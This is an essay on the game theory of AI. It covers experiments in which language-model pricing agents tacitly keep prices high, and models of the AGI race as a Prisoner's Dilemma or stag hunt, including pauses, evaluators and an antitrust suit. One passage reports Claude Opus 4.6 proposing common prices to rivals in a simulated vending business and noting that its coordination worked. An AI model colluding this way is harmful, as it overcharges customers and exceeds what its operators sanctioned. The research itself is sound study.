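Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't need this training because they have already learned from vast amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two sellers run by GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds, again with no communication except through prices. They told each model to maximise long-run profit and showed it the prices from the last 100 rounds. In 21 runs, they also warned the models against doing anything that would undermine profitability. In another 21, they told the models that a seller who undercuts its competitor will usually sell more.

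Both versions of the instructions led to prices above the one-shot equilibrium, and the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. Fish and colleagues report that the results hold for the much newer GPT-5.2. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports a replication with DeepSeek-V3.1 that found a weaker effect. Prices were above the one-shot level in 76 per cent of runs with the first version, but in only 29 per cent with the second.

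### Punishment or inertia

The models in the GPT-4 experiment wrote themselves a short plan each round. To test whether concern about price wars affected prices, Fish and colleagues reran early rounds with the plan replaced by a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount, so the content of the plans had a small effect on prices.

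There is less evidence that the models punished each other enough to make undercutting unprofitable. With the instructions that produced the highest prices, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent on average in the next round. The estimates imply that if the first seller kept its price down, the other would eventually cut its price by about a fifth as much. With that response, a seller in this market that started at the monopoly price could earn about 16 per cent more by undercutting permanently. The models may respond more strongly to large cuts than they do on average, but the measured response is too weak to explain the high prices.

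Lee's experiment raises the same doubt. It placed inexpensive versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek in markets of four sellers, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each of 11 combinations of models. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude markets captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini markets 72 per cent, DeepSeek markets 24 per cent and GPT markets none. But after the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about one time in five.

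Some of the high prices were plainly mistakes. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00. This was so far above the monopoly price that each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned in the one-shot equilibrium. GPT sellers often drifted to similar prices. In both cases, customers paid more without any benefit to the sellers.

Customers lose from high prices whether or not punishment sustains them, but the cause affects how long the prices are likely to last. If the models overlook a profitable price cut, a more capable model or an alert manager might find it and bring prices down. If punishment keeps prices high, more capable models could be better at punishing price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) warns that tests for punishment can miss programs that keep prices high without it.

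### Patience and the number of sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested the repeated-game account more directly by varying how far ahead the sellers, models based on DeepSeek-R1, were instructed to look. In their theoretical model, each round has the payoff order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

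| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

These results mostly fit the theory. Prices were high when both sellers valued the future and could see each other's past prices, and they fell when either condition failed. Prices rose with a third seller, which doesn't fit, but they fell sharply after that. The results from tests with GPT-5-mini fit less well. Two patient sellers charged 57 per cent more than the competitive price, but two short-sighted ones charged 29 per cent less. A seller that cared only about immediate profit wouldn't charge so little, so the models may have been reacting partly to the wording of the instructions.

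Results differ on what happens when sellers use different software. Keppo and colleagues found that a language model and a Q-learning program couldn't sustain high prices together, but pairing a large and a small version of the same model barely changed the final price. Lee found no significant overall difference between mixed markets and markets with one model. But markets that combined Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek had higher profits than the average of the corresponding single-model markets, because Gemini started with a high price and stopped cutting it early. The other models then charged slightly less than Gemini and took more of the profit.

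Whether pricing software keeps prices high also depends on how a firm sets it up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Models that were given the full price history and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Models that were given only a summary and updated a range of possible prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. Most of the standard learning programs in the study also ended up at that level, so the results for Q-learning don't apply to pricing software in general.

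### Real markets and possible remedies

A real seller faces changing costs, new competitors and customers whose behavior doesn't follow a fixed formula. It can also replace its software if profits disappoint. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple, and Keppo and colleagues note that firms began using language models for pricing too recently for much public data to exist. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes the size of the threat as still disputed.

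The best evidence from real firms comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and three co-authors found that in local markets with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is expected in a repeated game, since one seller can't keep prices up alone. However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how their prices moved, and they couldn't see what the programs were doing.

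If software can also send messages, collusion may be easier and more obvious. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a report by Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival sellers in a simulated vending business, and quotes the model's later note that "my pricing coordination worked".

American law generally requires an agreement before it treats high prices as collusion. The law covers sellers who agree on prices and then program their software to charge them, as some poster sellers on Amazon did. According to *Learning to Charge More*, the law generally doesn't cover programs that reach high prices without communicating. A leniency programme can't help much in such cases, because the firms may have nothing to confess.

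In Garra's tests of alternatives, warning the models against collusion in their instructions lowered prices but didn't remove the problem. Charging expected damages that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to the one-shot level, and adding an active competitor lowered them further. In the economic theory behind the damages test, damages that grow with the harm give an established cartel a reason to charge less, whereas a fixed fine doesn't affect the price it eventually charges, because the fine is the same however high the price.

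Keppo and colleagues had more success with a warning. When they told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, two patient sellers cut their prices almost to cost. But a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to include such a warning, and a regulator would struggle to check whether it had done so.

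## What game the race to advanced AI would be if played once

Many people who think AGI would be dangerous also think their own side has to build it quickly, because a rival will if they don't. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, trace versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen and to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made this argument in 2025 against a proposed ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically relevant work), warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). In September 2026, President Trump wrote of a slowdown that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make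 big AI companies bigger* (2026).

People usually present the argument "we must race because they will" as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is also good advice in a stag hunt, where a side should hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of the race in 2016. In their model, several teams each decide how much care to take. Care slows a team down, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Teams take less care if they strongly dislike the idea of a rival winning, or if they know how far the others have got. Every team in the model keeps developing AI, so it doesn't cover whether they would rather stop.

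### A race between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, begin with a single choice by two countries. Each picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to reducing risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

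- A is the value of developing AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second and adopting the other country's AGI.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first if the other accelerates. It is below 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost to each country of the dangers that acceleration brings, such as new weapons, war or losing control of the AGI. Both countries bear it if either accelerates.

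A country that accelerates while the other doesn't raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, where A − B is the first-mover advantage, and subtracts c. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a stag hunt if c is larger.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the game changes when c passes 2.

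| Outcome for one country | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates, the other doesn't (T) | 7 | 5 |
| Neither accelerates (R) | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 5 | 3 |
| The other accelerates, it doesn't (S) | 3 | 1 |
| Resulting game | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt |

If one country accelerates, the other scores 2 points more by accelerating too than by holding back, however large c is, because the danger already exists and holding back doesn't reduce it. Mutual acceleration is therefore an equilibrium in both games. With c at 3, a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is at least two-thirds. If c were 10, a probability of one-fifth would be enough.

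The result also depends on the other quantities. If accelerating barely improved a country's chances, so that x was 0.45, the threshold would fall from 2 to 0.4. If instead A were 50, the threshold would rise to 12. Nobody has measured any of these values. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum have questioned whether the winner would get a decisive advantage, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the country that comes second might benefit from copying the first.

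The model also leaves out any benefit of getting AGI sooner. Someone who expects AGI to cure major diseases might think that each year of delay does more harm than the added danger. In that case c is negative overall, both countries prefer racing over mutual restraint, and the game is Deadlock. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative c implausible, but people who think the dangers are small and the benefits urgent would disagree.

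### Who bears the risk

In RAND's model, c is the harm to a whole country. A government that cares about all its citizens would count all of that harm, but a company might count much less. We can adapt the model to two companies, though Abraham and colleagues don't.

Suppose A, B and x keep the same values, and the full cost of acceleration is 3 points for each company in the race, with 1 falling on the company's owners and 2 on everybody else. Companies that counted all 3 points would be in the stag hunt above, but if each counts only the point that falls on its owners, they are in the Prisoner's Dilemma in the other column. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second, neither company would hold back even if it were certain that the other would.

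Companies have reasons to count only part of the harm a disaster would do. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, while a disaster could kill other people. Fudenberg and Koh assume in their model that a disaster costs firms only their future profits, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the losses to society.

A government could correct this by charging companies that accelerate. A charge between 1 and 2 points turns the companies' Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. Above 2 points, holding back is dominant, because a company can avoid the charge by holding back but can't avoid the shared danger that way. But the government would have to collect the money before a disaster, for example by fining dangerous development or requiring insurance. Afterwards, the company might be unable to pay, and in the worst case no court would exist to enforce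 the charge.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper by Roussel and colleagues, calls loss of control a "public cost" because an AI that escapes control threatens both its developer and the rival. A nuclear warhead, by contrast, mainly harms the enemy, and endangers its owner through the enemy's response. The shared danger from AI gives even a selfish government a reason for restraint that it wouldn't have in an ordinary arms race, although its own share of the harm may be too small to outweigh the prize.

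### If restraint means that nobody builds it

RAND's two countries get AGI even if both hold back. Suppose instead that if both hold back, nobody builds it and each gets 0. A country that builds it safely gains W, and the other loses L. The first AGI has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, in which case each country loses D. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

Building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is more than 0 only if p is below W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing stops being dominant once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 per cent. The threshold is 50 per cent if a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The game is a stag hunt above the threshold and usually a Prisoner's Dilemma below it, though below it the game can also be Deadlock if L is smaller than W. For example,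 with W at 10, L at 5 and D at 90, each country would rather both race than both halt when p is below about 2.7 per cent.

L doesn't appear in the threshold because a country can't lose to a rival that isn't racing. Fear of defeat therefore gives a country no reason to break a halt that the other is keeping, but the larger L is, the surer the country must be that the other will keep it. Suppose W is 10, D is 90 and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. If L is 10, a country should hold back when it is at least 44 per cent sure that the other will too. If L is 50, it has to be at least 71 per cent sure.

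This is the main difference from RAND's model, in which the fear of coming second helps make racing dominant. If a halt would stop AGI, people who fear losing have a reason to insist on strict inspections, but if it would only slow the race, they also have a reason to cheat.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also rejected the Prisoner's Dilemma in a 2024 paper, calling the race a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. States race because they expect superintelligence to give its developer decisive military power. Katzke and Futerman argue that this expectation also makes racing more dangerous, since it raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control. In RAND's terms, the danger c rises with the first-mover advantage A. But if A doubles from 8 to 16, the threshold for c doubles from 2 to 4, so the game is a stag hunt only if c also rises above 4. Their conclusion therefore depends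 on how fast the danger grows with the advantage, which the structure of the game doesn't determine.

### When one side is ahead

Roussel and colleagues add a leader and a laggard. Each state either races, or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible, and one eventually wins. There is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the harm of a catastrophe, C, relative to that.

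In RAND's model, both countries bear the full danger as soon as either accelerates. Here the danger depends on how the winner behaved, so a state that pauses may prevent a catastrophe by winning anyway. If C is high enough, pausing is the better choice even against a rival that races. This gives four possible outcomes:

| Name in the paper | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Either both race or both pause |
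| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

When the two states are equally capable, the formulas in the paper's appendix imply the following values of C.

| Conditions | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

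Between the two values, the states are in a stag hunt. In the first row, a mutual pause can last only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The catastrophe has to be nearly nine times as bad before each state would pause without trusting the other.

Subversion requires a large lead. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both paused. Under the first row's conditions, when C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. In this range, the leader won't persuade the laggard to pause by setting an example, even if the laggard trusts the leader completely.

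Racing improves a state's chances less in the second row than in the first. A state that pauses against an equal rival that races wins 32 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent in the first row. This change has the same effect as raising x in RAND's model. Roussel and colleagues interpret the second row as showing that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible encourages states to pause, but the row can't represent that doubt because one of the two states always wins in their equations.

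The 15 per cent risk is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey of more than 2,700 people, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but a survey can't measure the true chance.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful to themselves, which would bring a stable pause closer. They cite opinion polls, open letters, an executive order by President Biden and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in September 2026 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). *The Selfish Moratorium* concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the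 major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

### The case that racing is dominant

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which the United States and China both know that AGI is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Both countries would share the risk of extinction while only the winner would get the prize, so the article concludes that ignoring the risk is rational for each of them.

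This doesn't follow. A country that would be destroyed loses just as much whether or not its rival is destroyed too. The risk doesn't affect its choice only if its rival is going to race anyway, because the danger then exists whatever it does.

A better argument for racing assumes that superintelligence will arrive whatever the two governments agree to, because other developers would continue or a halt would eventually break down. If defeat would also mean losing national independence, B could be far below zero. With A at 10, B at −30 and x at 0.25, the threshold in RAND's model is 10 instead of 2, so the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma at some levels of danger that would otherwise make it a stag hunt. Someone who also thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 or 2 per cent has little reason to hold back, even if he is sure that the other side will hold back.

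This argument is consistent, but each of its premises can be disputed. It is weakest if two governments could stop development almost everywhere, for instance because only a few companies can build the most advanced systems. It also assumes that the rival has the same goal. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, American policymakers may be responding to a race that China has not fully joined.

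A more modest version is only that neither side can check what the other is doing. Racing may then be each side's best response to what it expects the other to do, but it isn't dominant, and better inspections could change the decision. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts part of this view. In an essay quoted by NPR, he wrote that an agreement with China needs "ironclad verifiability" or has to be so limited that cheating "would not be militarily existential". The second condition amounts to keeping S, the payoff for complying while the other side cheats, high enough for the complying side to survive.

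### A safety agreement or a cartel

Amodei's essay, published on 12 September 2026, asked the leading AI companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The subscribers claim that the companies made an illegal agreement that will reduce the value of the subscriptions.

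Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down, but not to any company slowing down by itself. The plaintiffs say the coordination began to take shape in July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

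That statement describes the problem in the models above. If the companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, no selfish company will choose the separate restraint that the plaintiffs would allow. In a stag hunt, a company would slow down only if it trusted the others to do the same, and that trust is hard to build if they can't discuss it. The plaintiffs' approach could work if the law made each company pay for dangerous development, but it can't rely on competition alone.

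Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

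Smaller companies have the most obvious reason to worry about a slowdown. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that an industry-wide freeze would let the current leaders dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few companies with the most computing power and money. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies shut out of the market would have to sell themselves to a larger rival or close.

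How far this is true depends on whom the slowdown covers. A freeze on everyone would preserve Bellamy's six-month gap. If only the leaders stopped, his institute could catch up. A limit on the most dangerous capabilities would also let smaller companies catch up as far as the limit, unless only large companies could afford to follow the rules, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts. The article quotes Amodei as preferring regulation of "all US frontier AI companies", which would cover companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily. Such regulation would make private agreements less necessary, but established companies might still help write the rules.

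In the adapted version of RAND's model, two companies that accelerate each impose 2 points of harm on outsiders, or 4 in total. A slowdown that avoids this harm benefits the public if customers lose less than 4 points through higher prices and slower improvement. If the danger is imaginary, the slowdown only hurts customers. People who disagree about the size of the harm, c, will therefore disagree about whether the same agreement is a safety measure or a cartel.

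Higher profits for the companies wouldn't prove that the danger was an excuse, and they could help the agreement last. In the companies' Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 6 points if both hold back and 7 if it alone accelerates. If slowing down together also saved each company more than 1 point in spending or lost sales, neither would want to break the agreement, and the game would become a stag hunt. But the companies would also gain by exaggerating the danger, so a regulator couldn't rely on their word. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside the companies. This could help, though The American Conservative questions whether the evaluators he favours are independent of Anthropic.

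## Whether the race to advanced AI is a repeated game

In the models of the race so far, each side picks a pace once and keeps to it. But AI companies choose again each time they train a new system, and governments each time they set a budget, so each can respond to what a rival did last time. If the race is a repeated game, the threat of a faster race later could give both sides a reason to hold back now, even if racing would be the dominant strategy in a single round.

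The objection to treating the race to advanced AI as a repeated game is that it may have a winner. A company or country that builds AGI first might gain a lead that nobody can reverse, and a catastrophe might leave nobody able to retaliate. Most of what the players care about would then depend on a single round, and none of them would know beforehand which round it was.

Both descriptions could be right. The race may go on for years and still end suddenly. If so, the players' choices depend on how likely the race is to continue after each round.

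### A race that could end in any round

Abraham and colleagues combine the two views in a multi-round version of their RAND model. In each round, two countries choose between the baseline pace and the accelerated one. With probability p, AGI doesn't arrive and they choose again. If it does arrive, the game ends and they receive the payoffs of the single-round model. With A at 10, B at 2, x at 0.25 and c at 1, the payoffs are 7, 6, 5 and 3, which form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

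A round without AGI still brings some return from ordinary progress, such as better products. Suppose these interim payoffs are as follows.

| | Other is cautious | Other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 1, 1 | 0, 1.5 |
| **Accelerate** | 1.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma too, so accelerating pays more in any one round whether or not AGI arrives in it.

If both countries stay cautious until the end, each expects 6 points from AGI and 1 point from every round before it arrives. The expected number of earlier rounds is p/(1 − p), which is 4 when p is 0.8, so caution is worth 10 points. If both play grim trigger and one accelerates in the first round, it has a 20 per cent chance of getting AGI's payoff of 7 immediately. Otherwise it gets 1.5 for that round, and then both countries accelerate until AGI arrives, which is worth another 5 + 4 × 0.5 = 7 points. Accelerating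 is therefore worth 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 8.5 = 8.2 points, so the country does better to stay cautious.

When p is 0.3, caution is worth about 6.4 points and accelerating about 6.9. The two are equal when p is 0.5. Grim trigger can therefore sustain caution when p is above 0.5, meaning AGI is more likely than not to stay out of reach in each round, even though the single-round game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

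With these numbers, p works exactly as the discount factor does with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A country gains 1 point from accelerating alone if AGI arrives in that round, and loses 1 point from mutual acceleration if AGI arrives in a later one. The interim gain and loss are both half a point. The threshold would be 0.5 even if the interim payoffs were all zero. A government that also discounts the future needs a higher p, at least 0.625 if it values the next round at 0.8 of this one.

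A round in this model is the time a country needs to notice what its rival is doing and respond. Suppose AGI has an even chance of arriving within a year. If each country takes a year to respond, p is 0.5 and caution is only just possible. If each takes three months, p is about 0.84. Better monitoring can therefore make caution stable even if forecasts of when AGI will arrive stay the same.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that commit to one pace until AGI arrives, so that repetition gives them no chance to respond to each other. With the payoffs above, mutual caution is then not an equilibrium at any value of p, because a country that accelerates earns more both before AGI and when it arrives. Without threats, mutual caution could be an equilibrium only if accelerating were less profitable before AGI, perhaps because customers avoided rushed products. If accelerating alone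 brought an interim payoff of 0.5 instead of 1.5, mutual caution would be an equilibrium once p passed two-thirds.

### When a lead carries over

The model assumes that every round starts level, so a country that accelerates for a year without reaching AGI keeps no head start. This assumption strongly favours caution. If one round of unanswered acceleration instead gave a country a 75 per cent chance of winning from then on, even with both countries accelerating, the threshold for p would rise from 0.5 to about 0.78. Caution would survive above that threshold only because mutual acceleration lowers the interim payoffs. Without those payoffs, no value of p would be high enough.

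The model also keeps p constant across rounds, regardless of what the countries do. Accelerating would probably bring AGI sooner, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that its arrival may become more likely as knowledge builds up. If both governments expect p to fall permanently below 0.5 on some future date, they expect to race from that date on, and caution unravels backward from there as it does from a known last round.

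In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that repetition worsens the rivalry between the United States and China. Root begins with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country's dominant policy is to sabotage the other. In Root's analysis, the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike also make the rivalry worse.

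Repetition can strengthen the reason for sabotage when the damage from one round lasts into the next. If the rival never recovers, sabotage, like conquest, can yield more than cooperation in every later round too. A country that expects to be sabotaged later also has a reason to act first. Wonder weapons and pre-emptive strikes could both do such lasting damage. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, the country that held back can always respond at full strength.

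Root finds that cooperation becomes possible again when the model includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse of AI or the spread of dangerous systems.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Fudenberg and Koh's model centers on danger that accumulates. At every moment, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutional preparation, rises at a fixed rate, more slowly than the capability of a racing firm.

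There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow as the leading firm moves further ahead of safety research. A pause doesn't remove this risk immediately, because existing models remain above the threshold until safety research catches up.

A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Suppose racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 60 per cent a year, while its rival's racing lowers them at a rate of 40 per cent. Safety advances at half the speed of racing, and the risk does not depend on how far the leader is above the threshold. The alternative to racing is "pacing", in which both firms advance as fast as safety does.

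If both firms switch from racing to pacing, each gives up half its own growth, or 30 percentage points a year (all rates are continuous). But each avoids half the harm from its rival's growth, or 20 points, so the net loss is 10 points. Mutual pacing is better for both if it removes a risk of disaster greater than 10 per cent a year. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up the same 30 points and avoids none of the harm. The results fall into three regions.

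| Yearly risk above the safety threshold | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Only racing |
| 10 to 30% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 30% | Only pacing |

In the first region, the firms would rather both race than both pace, which is something like Deadlock. The public may not share that preference, since the firms count only their own lost profits. In the middle region both firms prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down alone, as in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead tries slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival never stops racing, the slowdown lowers the leader's expected profits by about 1.5 per cent.

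When the risk is above 30 per cent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Only a leader can gain this way. If the firms are level, one can't reduce the danger by slowing down while the other keeps racing, because the racing firm determines how far AI has moved ahead of safety.

These firms see each other's progress immediately, so neither can get ahead before the other responds. Like the two suspects who sat in the same room, neither can get the temptation payoff, T. Cheating leads straight to a race between equals, so grim trigger can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing to that race.

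Faster safety research also makes pacing easier, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. If safety advanced at three-quarters of racing speed, the boundaries between the regions would fall from 10 and 30 per cent to 5 and 15 per cent. But if AI is already far ahead of safety when the firms start, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would sacrifice years of growth and leave the firms exposed to the danger in the meantime. In this model, a company therefore has less reason to pause if it thinks safety research is far behind than if it thinks it is slightly behind.

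Pacing isn't always the most profitable way to cooperate either. Fudenberg and Koh describe cases in which both firms earn more by taking turns to race. This resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the temptation payoff T is so high that the players do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Taking turns is bad for everyone else, because each turn takes AI above the safety threshold.

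The figures of 60 and 40 per cent are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. In the model, the speed of safety research is also fixed, so neither firm can make pacing easier by spending more on safety. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though a government would probably consider more than the profits lost in a disaster.

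### Capabilities that rivals can't see

AI companies often use a new model internally before they release it. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a capability and deploying it. During the delay, only the firm that built the capability knows about it. A firm that starts racing therefore builds a lead before its rival finds out.

In the earlier calculations of late detection, a cheat lost his advantage once the other player responded. Here the cheat keeps its lead, because both firms race at the same speed from then on. With the figures used above, and firms that discount future profits at 25 per cent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these limits:

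| Yearly risk above the safety threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 11% | 4 months |
| 12% | 8 months |
| 15% | 20 months |
| 20% | 44 months |
| 30% or more | Any delay |

Secrecy matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. If the risk is 11 per cent, a six-month delay is enough to end the arrangement, although both firms would be better off keeping it. If the risk is below 10 per cent, pacing fails however short the delay, so openness wouldn't give the firms a reason to slow down.

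As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh propose "embedded evaluators", the kind of outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside the companies. If they report on models before deployment, the delay shrinks. A firm that dislikes the scrutiny can still gain by letting them in, because its rival then has less reason to fear a hidden lead. But the rival has to trust the evaluators, and the evaluators have to see every model that matters.

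### Stopping for good

A paused firm in this model can restart at any time, so it loses little by pausing first. In the companion paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never resume. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. This is again a stag hunt, but the first firm to stop gives up the race without knowing whether its rival will follow.

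If the firms can't monitor each other perfectly, the result is a war of attrition, in which each firm continues dangerous development at a loss to itself, hoping that the other will give up first. Both firms may want the race to end and still prolong it.

This suggests that small, reversible pauses are easier to start than a permanent halt. A company can pause for a month, see whether its rivals do the same, and resume if they don't. This is Schelling's method of dividing a large decision into small ones. Its usual weakness is that pausing for a month doesn't show that a company would accept a longer pause.

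### People in a simulated race

All these models assume players who calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company in a two-player race.

In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. They could see each other's earlier choices and positions. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share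 of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Players also earned a few points in each round:

| | Other chooses Safe | Other chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

On its own, each round is Deadlock, because Unsafe is dominant and both players earn more when both choose it. Any dilemma must come from the prize and the accumulated risk of a setback. The next table shows a player's expected payoff from a whole race of average length if neither player changes their choice.

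| Maximum risk of a setback | Both Safe (R) | Both Unsafe (P) | Unsafe against Safe (T) | Safe against Unsafe (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

The first row is still Deadlock, and the other two are stag hunts. If players never change their choices, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 per cent, and none of the three groups played with a risk in that range.

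But players could change their choice in any round, which again gave them a reason to choose Unsafe. Against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once in nine rounds finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, his chance of a setback is under 7 per cent, and he expects about 103 points instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han find that always choosing Safe isn't an equilibrium strategy even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent.

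The researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but from the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56.4 per cent of the time at 90 and 55.8 per cent at 60. After these results failed to match their model, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of only 10 per cent, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

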